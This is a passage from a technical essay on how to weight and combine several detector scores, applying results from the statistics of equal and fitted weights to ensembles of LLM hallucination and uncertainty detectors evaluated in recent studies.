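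Later simulations give conflicting results on how widely this advice applies. Dana and Dawes (2004), in *The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Predictions*, drew small samples from large real and synthetic datasets, derived weights from each sample and tested them on the whole dataset. They recommended equal weights, or weights proportional to each predictor's own correlation with the outcome, in almost every situation a social scientist is likely to meet. Nelson (2018), in *Simpler Isn't Better*, repeated part of the study with a range of parameters chosen to be plausible for social science, and favoured ordinary regression except in the rare case of strong prior knowledge about how the parameters are related. The advice therefore depends heavily on which correlations one considers realistic.

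A single financial ratio also predicted bankruptcy well. In a study by Robert Libby, bank loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, and were right 74% of the time. Linear models reached about 78% on the same task in other studies, but Dawes points out that the ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of Libby's firms correctly. The ratio beat the linear models by about one firm in 60, and Dawes singled it out after the results were known.

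### Why different weights give similar scores

Dawes explained the results by a flat maximum: weights near the best ones give almost the same output as the best ones. Take two standardised predictors X and Y with correlation r. The scores X + 2Y and 2X + Y give opposite opinions about which predictor matters more, but their correlation with each other is

(4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r)

This is 0.80 when the predictors are uncorrelated, 0.93 when r is 0.5, and 0.50 when r is −0.5. The result therefore depends on predictors that are not negatively correlated and on correct signs. Psychologists generally know the signs in advance, for example that better exam results predict better grades. Assuming the sign is less safe with detectors, since three of the six hallucination detectors in Cherif's benchmark had the wrong one.

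Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, tried to put a general limit on the loss from equal weights. If the predictors are uncorrelated, and they and the outcome all have a variance of 1, using α instead of a predictor's best coefficient β reduces the explained variance by (β − α)². Wainer assumed that the best coefficients are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, replaced them all with 0.5, and concluded that the expected loss with k predictors is less than k/96 of the outcome's variance.

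This bound contains an arithmetic error. The average squared distance from the middle of an interval of width 0.5 is 0.5²/12, or 1/48, so the expected loss should be k/48. James Laughlin published a correction to the theorem in 1978. Rozeboom (1979), in *Sensitivity of a Linear Composite of Predictor Items to Differential Item Weighting*, raised a more basic objection. With uncorrelated predictors, the squared coefficients sum to the share of variance explained, which cannot exceed 1. Coefficients that average 0.5 have squares that average more than 0.25, so Wainer's assumptions can hold for at most three predictors.

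Wainer added that the result holds for any interval of width 0.5, but the same absolute loss can be a much larger share of the explained variance. Equal weights lose about 8% of the explained variance when the coefficients are between 0.25 and 0.75, and a quarter of it when they are between 0 and 0.5. Wainer advised first dropping predictors with very small coefficients, which avoids some of this loss but requires knowing which ones they are.

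Equal weights also have advantages that do not depend on this theorem. Wainer summarises those that Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth found when they compared equal and fitted weights in 1975. Equal weights require no data to estimate, outliers in the sample cannot distort them, and they almost never do drastically worse than fitted weights. Einhorn and Hogarth still preferred fitted weights when a large sample showed that the true weights differed, while Wainer recommended equal weights even then. Laughlin (1979), in *A Bayesian Alternative to Least Squares and Equal Weighting Coefficients in Regression*, notes that Wainer moderated this view in 1978. Laughlin's own method starts from equal weights and adjusts them using the data, much like shrinkage in economic forecasting.

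Rozeboom also worked out a better guide to when equal weights are safe. Let v be the standard deviation of the best weights divided by their mean, and let r be the average correlation between m standardised predictors. Then the squared correlation between the best-weighted score and the equally weighted one is roughly

1 / (1 + v²(1 − a)), where a = mr / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Suppose the best weights for three detectors are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, so that v² is 0.14. If every pair of detectors has a correlation of 0.5, the score using these weights has a correlation of 0.98 with the plain average. If the detectors are uncorrelated, the correlation between the two scores is 0.94.

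The formula can be inaccurate when predictors form separate groups. For example, two probes and two judges might have a correlation of 0.8 within each pair and 0.1 between a probe and a judge. If the best weights favour the probes four to one, the formula gives a correlation of 0.94 between the score with those weights and the simple average, but the true figure is 0.88. Rozeboom concluded, more modestly than Wainer, that "second-digit precision in item weighting is generally a waste of effort."

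### Dominance between cases

Correlations between scores describe a whole dataset, but one can often tell that the weights do not affect how two particular cases rank. One case dominates another if it scores at least as high on every detector and higher on at least one, and any positive weights then rank it higher. The scores below are invented and standardised.

| Case | Probe | Judge | Consistency check | Equal weights | Weights 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | Weights 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 |
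|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.87 | 1.10 | 0.61 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.90 |
| D | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.28 |

Case A dominates case B, so A comes out as more suspicious whatever the weights. It does not dominate C, because C has the higher judge score. But suppose the developer knows that the probe deserves at least as much weight as the judge, and the judge at least as much as the consistency check. Writing Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃ for A's lead over C on the three detectors, the difference between their combined scores is

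w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + w₃Δ₃ = (w₁ − w₂)Δ₁ + (w₂ − w₃)(Δ₁ + Δ₂) + w₃(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + Δ₃)

None of the factors w₁ − w₂, w₂ − w₃ and w₃ is negative, so A ranks above C if the running totals of its leads are all positive. The leads are 1.0, −0.5 and 0.1, which give running totals of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.6. A therefore ranks above C for any weights with w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ w₃ ≥ 0, a relation called cumulative dominance. This includes equal weights and using the probe alone, which has weights (1, 0, 0). Only the last column, which gives the judge the most weight, puts C first. Neither relation holds between A and D. Equal weights put D first, while a heavy weight on the probe puts A first.

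Dominance helped settle a political argument in 1974, when the Denver police wanted new ammunition. The two sides were arguing over particular bullets. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman instead asked policymakers which properties mattered and had ballistics experts rate the bullets on them. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman used equal ones and found a bullet with more stopping power and a lower risk of injury than the one in use. Dawes notes that all but eight bullets were inferior to some other bullet, so any positive weights would have picked one of those eight.

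Şimşek, in *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics* (2013), measured how common these relations are in 51 real datasets from fields such as medicine, economics and sport, each with 12 to 601 objects and 3 to 21 attributes. Şimşek fitted a regularised linear regression to each dataset and checked, for every pair of objects, whether the signs of the weights, or their signs and order, were enough to determine the regression's choice between the two.

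| Share of pairs | Mean | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance, original attributes | 25% | 16% | 0–91% |
| Cumulative dominance, original attributes | 58% | 62% | 11–94% |
| Dominance, attributes split into high and low | 51% | 54% | 7–100% |
| Cumulative dominance, attributes split into high and low | 87% | 89% | 61–100% |

These figures include pairs that tie. On the original attributes, picking the cumulatively dominant object and guessing when there was none gave on average 91% of the regression's accuracy. Doing the same with simple dominance gave 77%. Guessing every time would already give about 63%, because the regression itself was right in only 79% of pairs on average. So knowing only the signs of the weights often leaves many pairs undecided, but knowing their order as well decides most of them.

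How often one case dominates another also depends on the number of detectors and the correlation between them. If m detectors give independent continuous scores unrelated to the outcome, the chance that one of two cases dominates the other is 2/2ᵐ, or 25% for three detectors and about 3% for six. Positive correlation makes dominance more common, because a case that scores high on one detector then tends to score high on the others.

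Dominance limits how much the choice of weights can change AUROC. If one case dominates the other in 80% of the pairs of one bad and one good case, any two sets of positive weights rank those pairs the same way. Their AUROCs can therefore differ by at most 0.20, and they usually differ by much less because the changes in the remaining pairs partly cancel.

### Two detectors with normally distributed scores

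A simple model shows how much accuracy is at stake. Suppose two detectors give normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1 among good cases and 1 among bad ones. The average bad case scores d₁ higher than the average good case on the first detector and d₂ higher on the second, and within each class the two scores have correlation ρ. A weighted score then separates the classes by

d(w) = (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂) / √(w₁² + w₂² + 2ρw₁w₂)

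standard deviations. Its AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The √2 comes from comparing two random cases, since the difference between their scores has twice the variance of one score.

The separation is greatest when w₁ is proportional to d₁ − ρd₂ and w₂ to d₂ − ρd₁. The table gives results for d₁ = 1.5 and ρ = 0.5, with a second detector that is nearly as good as the first and then with one that is much weaker.

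| | d₂ = 1.3 | d₂ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the weaker detector | 0.821 | 0.638 |
| AUROC of the better detector | 0.856 | 0.856 |
| AUROC with equal weights | 0.874 | 0.793 |
| AUROC with the best weights | 0.875 | 0.860 |
| Best weights | 0.61 and 0.39 | 1.25 and −0.25 |

With two similar detectors, the best weights are far from equal but raise the AUROC by only about 0.002 over equal weights. The bad case scores higher on both detectors in 74% of bad–good pairs, and the good case scores higher on both in 6%. Weights can change the ranking only in the other 20% of pairs, and equal weights rank nearly as many of those correctly as the best weights do. A developer who fits weights on a small calibration set can therefore gain only about 0.002 and could easily lose more than that to estimation error.

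With d₂ = 0.5, the first detector is dominant, and averaging lowers the AUROC from 0.856 to 0.793. The best weight on the weaker detector is negative because that detector carries little information about whether a case is bad but shares part of its noise with the better one. Subtracting a quarter of its score removes some of that noise, though the AUROC is only 0.004 higher than with the better detector alone. A developer who requires non-negative weights should use only the better detector, because any positive weight on the weaker one moves further from the optimum. The best weight on the weaker detector is zero when d₂ = ρd₁, which is this model's version of forecast encompassing.

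Averaging beats the better detector when the separation with equal weights is greater than d₁:

(d₁ + d₂) / √(2(1 + ρ)) > d₁

Multiplying by the square root and dividing by d₁ gives

d₂/d₁ > √(2(1 + ρ)) − 1

*Ignoring information in binary choice with continuous variables* (Hogarth and Karelaia, 2004) derives a more general condition for when one predictor beats an equally weighted set. For two predictors, it reduces to the same inequality, with their correlations to the outcome replacing d₁ and d₂ and their overall correlation with each other replacing ρ. A single predictor therefore does best when the predictors differ a lot in quality and correlate strongly with one another.

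The next table applies the condition to a better detector, with an AUROC of 0.856. The last column shows where the best weight on the second detector turns positive.

| Correlation ρ | Minimum d₂/d₁ for averaging to help | Second detector's AUROC at that ratio | Second detector's AUROC where its best weight is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.670 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.781 | 0.702 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.829 | 0.802 |

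If the correlation is 0.5 and the second detector's AUROC is between 0.702 and 0.781, the second detector should get a small positive weight, but less than a plain average gives it. In this range, learned weights can beat both the plain average and the first detector alone, if there are enough labels to estimate them. At a correlation of 0.8, averaging helps only if the second detector is almost as good as the first.

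Adding more detectors barely changes the condition. If one detector has separation d₁ and the others have d₂, with every correlation equal to 0.5, the minimum ratio is 0.72 for five detectors and approaches 0.71 as the number grows. However, a single weak detector can make a good ensemble noticeably worse. Adding the detector with separation 0.5 to the pair with separations 1.5 and 1.3 lowers the equal-weight AUROC from 0.874 to 0.830. Dropping it requires only enough labels to recognise that it is weak, which is easier than estimating three weights.

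Results on real data also show that a single predictor can be enough. Hogarth and Karelaia cite a comparison by Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues on 20 datasets. It included a rule called take-the-best, which chooses between two options using only the most predictive attribute on which they differ. With yes-or-no attributes, the rule was right on 71% of new pairs, compared with 69% for equal weights and 68% for regression. With the original numerical values, where take-the-best relies almost entirely on one attribute, it tied with regression at 76%.

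### Where the model breaks down

When scores are normally distributed and have the same spread and correlation in both classes, a weighted sum is the best way to combine them, and the same weights are best at every threshold. Real detector scores can violate these assumptions.

A detector with heavy-tailed scores can dominate the average. Suppose a detector gives 0 to 99% of good cases and 10 to the remaining 1%. Its standard deviation is about 1, so standardising leaves the high scores almost unchanged. When these scores are averaged with those of a normally distributed detector, the high-scoring good cases rank above nearly everything else. If the alarm threshold allows 1% false positives, these cases make up the entire 1%. Capping the scores or converting them to ranks reduces this effect, but discards information if extreme scores really do indicate bad cases.

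Averaging can also lose accuracy when each detector catches a different kind of failure. In a simple example, two detectors have independent noise. Half of the bad cases score 3 standard deviations higher on the first detector and are normal on the second, and the other half are the reverse. Each detector alone has an AUROC of about 0.74, because it is nearly perfect on its own kind of failure and no better than chance on the other. The average reaches 0.93, but taking the higher of the two scores reaches 0.97. At a 1% false-positive rate, the average catches 42% of bad cases and the higher score catches 67%. No fixed weights can close this gap, because the two detectors are equally useful overall.

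Errors in the normal model also matter more at very low false-positive rates. At a 1% false-positive rate, the better detector, with d₁ = 1.5, catches 20% of bad cases on its own. Averaging it with the detector at d₂ = 1.3 raises the catch rate to 24%, but averaging it with the one at d₂ = 0.5 lowers the rate to 12%.

If the spreads differ, the detector with the higher AUROC can catch fewer bad cases at the 1% setting. Suppose a second detector's bad cases score 1.3 higher on average but have a standard deviation of 2. Its AUROC is 0.72, below the first detector's 0.856, yet it catches 30% of bad cases at the 1% setting because more of them score extremely high.

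## Nineteen hallucination scores combined with 100 labelled answers

The two-detector model predicts that averaging helps when detectors are about equally good and hurts when one is dominant. Both outcomes occurred with real hallucination detectors in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2025). The study compared a plain average, performance-based weights and fitted models on the same answers. It used 19 detectors, two language models (Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini) and two question sets, TriviaQA (trivia) and GSM8K (school maths problems). The calibration set had only 100 labelled answers. Both language models date from 2024 and are much weaker than current ones, so the detectors might rank differently today.

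### The detectors

All 19 detectors estimate how uncertain the model is about its answer, without consulting outside sources:

- Seven use the probabilities that the model gave to its words. MARS, for example, gives more weight to the words that matter most for answering the question. Semantic entropy samples five answers, groups those with the same meaning, and measures how spread out the groups are.
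- Seven measure how well several answers to the same or a reworded question agree.
- Three use the model's internals. They don't work on GPT-4o-mini, which leaves 16 detectors for that model.
- Two ask the model itself, either whether the answer is true or how confident it is on a scale from 0 to 100.

Two of the detectors had already been trained on many labelled samples. LARS, a small language model that reads the question, the answer and the word probabilities, was trained on 18,000 samples from TriviaQA, GSM8K and NaturalQA. SAPLMA, a probe, was trained on 13,000 samples from TriviaQA and GSM8K. The figure of 100 labelled answers therefore covers only the labels used to combine the scores.

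### The prediction rejection ratio

Bakman and colleagues measure performance by the prediction rejection ratio, or PRR. Suppose a developer withholds answers one at a time, starting with the most suspicious, and records the accuracy of the remaining answers at each step. Let A be the area under the resulting curve. PRR compares this area with those for a random order and a perfect one:

PRR = (A(detector) − A(random)) / (A(perfect) − A(random))

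PRR is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for a useless one. A negative value means the detector tends to give higher uncertainty to correct answers than to wrong ones, as Malinin and Gales (2020) explain in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*.

Malinin and Gales use a slightly different curve. They replace each rejected answer with a correct one and track the errors left in the whole set. If a share e of the answers is wrong, the area between the detector's curve and the random one is e(1 − e)(AUROC − ½), and for a perfect detector it is e(1 − e)/2. Dividing the first by the second gives

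PRR = 2 × AUROC − 1

The version that tracks the accuracy of the remaining answers has no such exact link to AUROC, because it gives extra weight to the answers a detector ranks as least suspicious. Suppose a model gives two right and two wrong answers. One detector ranks them, from most to least suspicious, as right, wrong, wrong, right. Another ranks them as wrong, right, right, wrong. Both have an AUROC of 0.5, but the first has a PRR of 0.29 and the second −0.29, because the second detector ranks a wrong answer as least suspicious.

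PRR values from different papers are not always comparable. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) also tracks the quality of the remaining answers, but *ReDAct* (2026) stops the curve once half of the predictions are rejected.

### How the scores were prepared and combined

Bakman and colleagues used the scores in three forms: raw, standardised, and converted to probabilities with isotonic regression. Unlike standardising, isotonic regression needs labels. It finds the probabilities that best fit those labels without ever falling as the score rises.

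They then tried seven ways of combining the scores. The simplest were the minimum, the maximum and the plain average. The fourth was an average weighted by each detector's PRR on the calibration set, and the fifth was a vote that counts how many detectors exceed a threshold. The last two were a linear model and a decision tree, both fitted to the 100 labels. Nineteen detectors can form more than 500,000 ensembles, so in the main experiment they tested only the ensemble of all 19.

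The table gives the PRR of the main rules on standardised scores.

| | TriviaQA, Llama | TriviaQA, GPT | GSM8K, Llama | GSM8K, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single detector | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Average | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Performance-weighted average | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Linear model | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

Small differences in this table mean little. Bakman and colleagues used 1,000 test questions per set in their threshold and robustness tests. If the ensemble results also come from 1,000 answers, 300 of them wrong, a PRR of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.03, based on the Hanley-McNeil formula and the link between PRR and AUROC. The standard error of a difference between two rules is somewhat smaller because all the rules score the same answers.

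On TriviaQA with Llama, the four results are within 0.02 of each other, which is practically a tie. On GSM8K with GPT, the weighted average, the linear model and the best detector are also practically tied, and the plain average is only 0.02 behind the best detector.

The other two columns show real differences, in opposite directions. On TriviaQA with GPT, the average scored 0.06 above the best detector, and the linear model gained nothing. On GSM8K with Llama, the average scored 0.10 below the best detector. Weighting by performance recovered 0.04 of this gap, and the linear model recovered all of it.

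The linear model was never worse than the best single detector, so it was the safest of the three combinations, but its largest gain was only 0.02. Every rule's mean PRR over the four columns was between 0.72 and 0.76. Bakman and colleagues report gains of up to 0.06 from ensembling, which matches the gain from averaging on TriviaQA with GPT.

They repeated their threshold and robustness tests five times with different seeds, but they don't report how many times they ran the ensembles. This matters most for the linear model, because another draw of 100 calibration answers would give it different weights.

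### Was the best detector chosen in hindsight?

Bakman and colleagues compare the ensembles with "the most effective individual UE [uncertainty estimation] method", but they don't describe choosing this detector on the calibration set. *TruthTorchLM* (Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) reports separate results for 12 of the 19 detectors on the same models and question sets. In those results, LARS had PRRs of 0.783, 0.766, 0.719 and 0.686, which round to the four values in the first row of the table. The best single detector therefore appears to be the one with the highest test result.

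This makes the row somewhat too favourable to selection. LARS led the next-best detector by only 0.03 to 0.08, while a PRR measured on 100 answers, 30 of them wrong, has a standard error of about 0.09. A developer who picked the detector with the best calibration result would therefore sometimes have picked one worse than LARS. But a developer who knew that LARS was trained on both question sets could reasonably have chosen it without using the calibration set.

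### Why averaging failed on the maths questions

The *TruthTorchLM* results can show whether weak detectors made averaging less effective. On GSM8K with Llama, LARS had a PRR of 0.72 and SAPLMA 0.64, while the median of the 12 detectors was 0.39. Verbalised confidence had 0.23. Self-detection, which compares answers to reworded questions, had 0.09, and the attention score, computed from the model's internals, had −0.02. On TriviaQA with GPT, where averaging worked best, the detectors' scores were much closer together. LARS had 0.77, the median was 0.67 and the weakest detector had 0.51.

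In an appendix, Bakman and colleagues repeated the ensemble experiment without LARS and SAPLMA. The table combines both runs and sorts them by how far the median detector falls below the best. The medians come from the detectors that *TruthTorchLM* covers.

| | Median's shortfall from the best detector | Average's PRR minus the best detector's |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Llama, without trained detectors | 0.09 | +0.06 |
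| TriviaQA, GPT, without trained detectors | 0.09 | +0.08 |
| TriviaQA, GPT, all detectors | 0.10 | +0.06 |
| TriviaQA, Llama, all detectors | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| GSM8K, GPT, without trained detectors | 0.18 | −0.01 |
| GSM8K, GPT, all detectors | 0.22 | −0.02 |
| GSM8K, Llama, without trained detectors | 0.26 | −0.03 |
| GSM8K, Llama, all detectors | 0.33 | −0.10 |

The average does worse when the best detector is further ahead of the rest. The eight rows are not independent, since the two runs share most of their detectors. The best detector's PRR is also used in both columns, which produces some of the pattern by itself. Still, the shortfalls range from 0.09 to 0.33, far more than chance would explain.

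Averaging did so badly in the full ensemble because LARS, the dominant detector, received only one nineteenth of the weight. The number of weak detectors alone does not explain this. On GSM8K, removing LARS and SAPLMA made weak detectors a larger share of the ensemble, but the average's deficit with Llama shrank from 0.10 to 0.03.

Overlap between the detectors probably made this worse. Ten of the 19 use a second model to judge whether several answers mean the same thing. Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Not Design, Learn* that such detectors did worse on GSM8K. They attributed this to the comparison step, since two worked solutions can look alike as text and still end in different numbers. With Llama, semantic entropy's performance fell from 0.65 on TriviaQA to 0.42 on GSM8K. Detectors that share this weakness tend to make the same mistakes, so their errors don't cancel,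 yet these ten have more than half the weight in a plain average.

Weighting by PRR only partly solves the problem because the weights stay fairly close to equal. If the *TruthTorchLM* results for the 12 detectors on GSM8K with Llama were used as weights, LARS would get 16% of the total weight, compared with 8% in a plain average. The rule also ignores overlap, so ten similar detectors would still count ten times.

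### What the linear model owed to LARS

With 19 detectors and 100 answers, the linear model had about five labels per weight, far fewer than the 15 to 20 in Dawes's rule of thumb. It probably did well anyway because one detector, LARS, was clearly better than the rest. Learning to give LARS most of the weight takes far fewer labels than learning the best balance among 19 similar detectors.

The appendix results support this explanation:

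| Without LARS and SAPLMA | TriviaQA, Llama | TriviaQA, GPT | GSM8K, Llama | GSM8K, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single detector | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Average | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Linear model | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Without the trained detectors, the linear model fell 0.06 below the best single detector on GSM8K with GPT. It beat the average only on GSM8K with Llama, by 0.03. The best detector also varied. For Llama, it was SAR, a relative of semantic entropy, on both question sets. For GPT, it was verbalised confidence on TriviaQA, and on GSM8K it was asking whether the answer is true. Choosing the best detector would therefore have required labels for each combination of model and question set.

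LARS was dominant on GSM8K only because its training data included thousands of labelled maths answers. In *Do Not Design, Learn*, LARS had a PRR of 0.71 on GSM8K with Llama-3-8B after training on maths, but 0.35 after training only on TriviaQA and NaturalQA. A developer with no labelled maths answers beyond the 100 would have had a mediocre LARS and an ensemble more like the one in the appendix.

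Fitted models do better with larger calibration sets. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), they had a higher AUROC than the best single detector in 30 of 32 settings.

A better detector can matter more than better weights. *TruthTorchLM* also includes a method, not among the 19, in which several language models work together to check an answer. It had a PRR of 0.88 on GSM8K with GPT, while the best combination in Bakman and colleagues' main experiment reached 0.72. The same method was one of the weaker ones on TriviaQA with Llama, with a PRR of 0.35.

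### Raw scores, isotonic regression and decision trees

Combining raw scores mostly failed. Their plain average had PRRs of 0.66, 0.76, 0.44 and 0.55, in the same column order as before, and was worse than the standardised average every time. The raw maximum did worst, with 0.09 on TriviaQA and −0.02 on GSM8K for Llama. The attention score in *TruthTorchLM* had the same two PRRs. That score is a sum of many logarithms and can be far larger than a probability, so it was probably the highest of the 19 raw scores for nearly every answer. The other 18 detectors would then have had almost no effect on the maximum.

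The linear model worked with raw scores, reaching PRRs of 0.82, 0.72, 0.73 and 0.68, because its coefficients can correct for differences in scale. Standardising the inputs changed its PRR on TriviaQA with GPT from 0.72 to 0.77, although this would not change the predictions of an ordinary regression. The fit may have included a penalty on large coefficients, or the two versions may have used different calibration answers. If they used different answers, the 0.05 difference gives an idea of how much the linear model's results vary by chance.

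Isotonic regression gave mixed results for the plain average. It raised the PRR from 0.62 to 0.68 on GSM8K with Llama, where flattening useless detectors should help most, but lowered it from 0.67 to 0.62 on GSM8K with GPT. Combined with the linear model, it gave 0.82, 0.77, 0.75 and 0.72, the best overall result of any rule. These scores are 0.00 to 0.04 higher than those of the best single detector, but some of that lead may be luck because many rules were compared on the same test data.

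The decision tree scored between 0.43 and 0.47 in every column, far below the best single detector. A tree sorts answers into a few groups and gives every answer in a group the same score, so it cannot rank answers within a group. It also chooses each split from 19 detectors using at most 100 answers, so it can easily pick a detector that did well by luck.

### Thresholds from another question set

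PRR, like AUROC, doesn't depend on a threshold, so Bakman and colleagues separately tested whether a threshold chosen on one set of questions works on another. They used 500 calibration answers and 1,000 test answers, and averaged the results over five seeds. For every target recall from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.001, they found the threshold that reached the target on the calibration set and measured its recall on the test set. The average recall error is the mean absolute difference between the target recall and the test recall. It would be 0.5 if every threshold flagged all the test answers, or if every threshold flagged none.

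The table gives this error for five detectors with Llama.

| Test set | TriviaQA | TriviaQA | TriviaQA | GSM8K | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Threshold set on** | **TriviaQA** | **NaturalQA** | **GSM8K** | **GSM8K** | **TriviaQA** |
| LARS | 0.035 | 0.117 | 0.130 | 0.022 | 0.171 |
| Asking whether the answer is true | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 | 0.022 | 0.260 |
| Attention score | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.261 | 0.020 | 0.288 |
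| MARS | 0.035 | 0.025 | 0.077 | 0.019 | 0.088 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 | 0.020 | 0.068 |

When the thresholds are set and tested on the same kind of question, the recall errors are about what chance would produce. If 30% of the answers are wrong, the thresholds are based on 150 wrong answers and tested on 300, and sampling error alone gives an average recall error of about 0.03. Moving between trivia and maths raised the error above 0.25 for some detectors. Only four of the 19 stayed below 0.10 in every combination of model and question sets: MARS, semantic entropy and two versions of eccentricity, which measures how far apart the sampled answers are.

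LARS did worst of all with GPT. Its error on GSM8K was 0.025 with a threshold set on GSM8K but 0.395 with one set on TriviaQA, close to the 0.5 error from flagging every answer or none. LARS still ranked the answers within each set better than any other detector, so its typical scores must differ between trivia and maths. As a result, the same threshold flags a very different share of wrong answers in each. A fitted ensemble that relies heavily on LARS could have the same problem.

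Bakman and colleagues also placed an instruction to answer confidently before each question. This made many detectors less accurate, especially those that use GPT's word probabilities. Detectors that compare several answers were less affected. An average over both kinds might therefore be less affected by such prompts than weights concentrated on LARS, which uses word probabilities. The researchers ran these tests and the threshold tests only on single detectors, so they did not measure how well weights learned on trivia would work on maths or under a misleading prompt.

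## Hallucination ensembles trained on hundreds of labelled answers

With 100 labelled answers, learned weights rarely did much better than the best single detector. The strongest evidence for learning the weights comes from two studies at CVS Health by Bouchard, Chauhan and a colleague, which used several hundred labelled answers.

### Tuning the weights and the threshold

In the first study, Bouchard and Chauhan took 1,000 questions from each of six benchmarks, two with maths problems, two with multiple-choice questions and two with open questions. They scored Gemini 1.0 Pro's answers with detectors that included six consistency checks, two scores based on word probabilities, and judges. All scores run from 0 to 1.

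They either tuned the weights for AUROC and then the threshold for F1, or tuned both together for F1. F1 combines precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the threshold accepts. With five-fold cross-validation, each round of tuning used 800 labelled answers.

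The tuned ensemble ranked first or second by AUROC on four of the six benchmarks. The table shows F1 scores with the weights and threshold tuned jointly.

| | Best single detector | Tuned ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| SVAMP (maths) | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| CSQA (multiple choice) | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| AI2-ARC (multiple choice) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| NQ-Open (open questions) | 0.57 | 0.57 |
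| PopQA (open questions) | 0.53 | 0.49 |

The ensemble gained 0.04 on GSM8K and lost as much on PopQA, and the other four results are nearly tied. A high F1 can also be misleading. Gemini answered 70% of the SVAMP questions correctly, so accepting every answer would give an F1 of 0.82. On NQ-Open, where it got 28% right, accepting every answer would give 0.44.

The best single detector was chosen with hindsight, but a developer could have found a good one without much luck. Two closely related consistency checks had the highest F1 on all six benchmarks. Both use a language-inference model to compare answers. Other detectors were less dependable. For example, the lowest word probability in an answer was an excellent signal on NQ-Open but one of the worst on GSM8K.

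Tuning the weights and threshold together seems to have been unstable. On PopQA, the ensemble's average precision of 0.41 and average recall of 0.69 would give an F1 of 0.51, but its average F1 over the five folds was 0.49. This kind of gap appears when precision and recall vary from fold to fold. On NQ-Open, the same calculation gives 0.61, but the reported F1 was 0.57. The best single detector shows no such gap on either benchmark. F1 changes in small jumps as answers cross the threshold, so many combinations of weights and threshold do almost equally well on the labelled answers, and the search can pick one that did well by chance.

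### Thirty-two comparisons with the best single detector

The second study, *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, is much larger. Chauhan, Vipin Gyanchandani and Bouchard tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on nine datasets. There were two datasets each for maths, factual questions, programming problems and long answers, and one for reading comprehension. They merged the two programming datasets for the main comparison, which left eight results per model, or 32 in all.

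Nineteen detectors scored the short answers, a different set from the 19 in the study by Bakman and colleagues. Fifteen detectors scored the programs. For long answers, a language model split each paragraph into an average of about 32 claims, and eight detectors scored each claim. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the short answers by comparing them with reference answers. Two people checked 400 of these labels and agreed with 98.8% and 96.2% of them.

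Chauhan and colleagues split each dataset 25 times at random, with 70% for training and 30% for testing, and averaged the results. They compared four ways of learning to combine the scores:

- Logistic regression, with a penalty on large coefficients.
- A weighted average with non-negative weights that sum to 1, as in the first study.
- A random forest, which averages several hundred decision trees, each fitted to a different random sample of the labelled answers.
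- Gradient boosting, which adds decision trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the trees before it.

With the full training set, the best of these four had a higher AUROC than the best single detector in 30 of the 32 settings. The exceptions were BigMath, a maths dataset, with Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.85 against 0.86 for the single detector) and SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, with GPT-4o-mini (a tie at 0.78).

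Both sides of this comparison benefit from hindsight. The single detector is the one with the best test result, which makes it too strong a baseline. The ensemble is the best of four methods for each setting, but a developer would have to choose one beforehand. The appendix gives every method's AUROC to two decimals, so the results can be counted separately for each method.

| | Better than the best detector | Tied | Worse | Mean difference in AUROC |
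|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 25 | 5 | 2 | +0.017 |
| Weighted average | 24 | 6 | 2 | +0.013 |
| Random forest | 24 | 5 | 3 | +0.023 |
| Gradient boosting | 19 | 6 | 7 | +0.010 |
| Best of the four | 29 | 2 | 1 | +0.026 |

(The best of the four has 29 wins here and not 30 because one win, by 0.004, disappears in rounding.)

A developer who had chosen logistic regression in advance would have done worse than the best single detector only twice, so the result does not depend on choosing the method in hindsight. But the typical gain is small, less than 0.02.

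Both losses for logistic regression were on maths with Gemini 2.5 Flash, where one detector, P(True), clearly outperformed the others. P(True) is the probability the model gives to the word "True" when asked whether its answer is true. It had an AUROC of 0.86 on both maths datasets, while the next-best detector had 0.81 on one and 0.75 on the other.

Logistic regression did poorly in the first study but not in the second, where Chauhan and colleagues used cross-validation to choose among 18 settings for the penalty on the coefficients. A weaker penalty might explain the first study's poor result, but the footnote on that regression does not describe how they fitted it.

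### A search that missed the best detector

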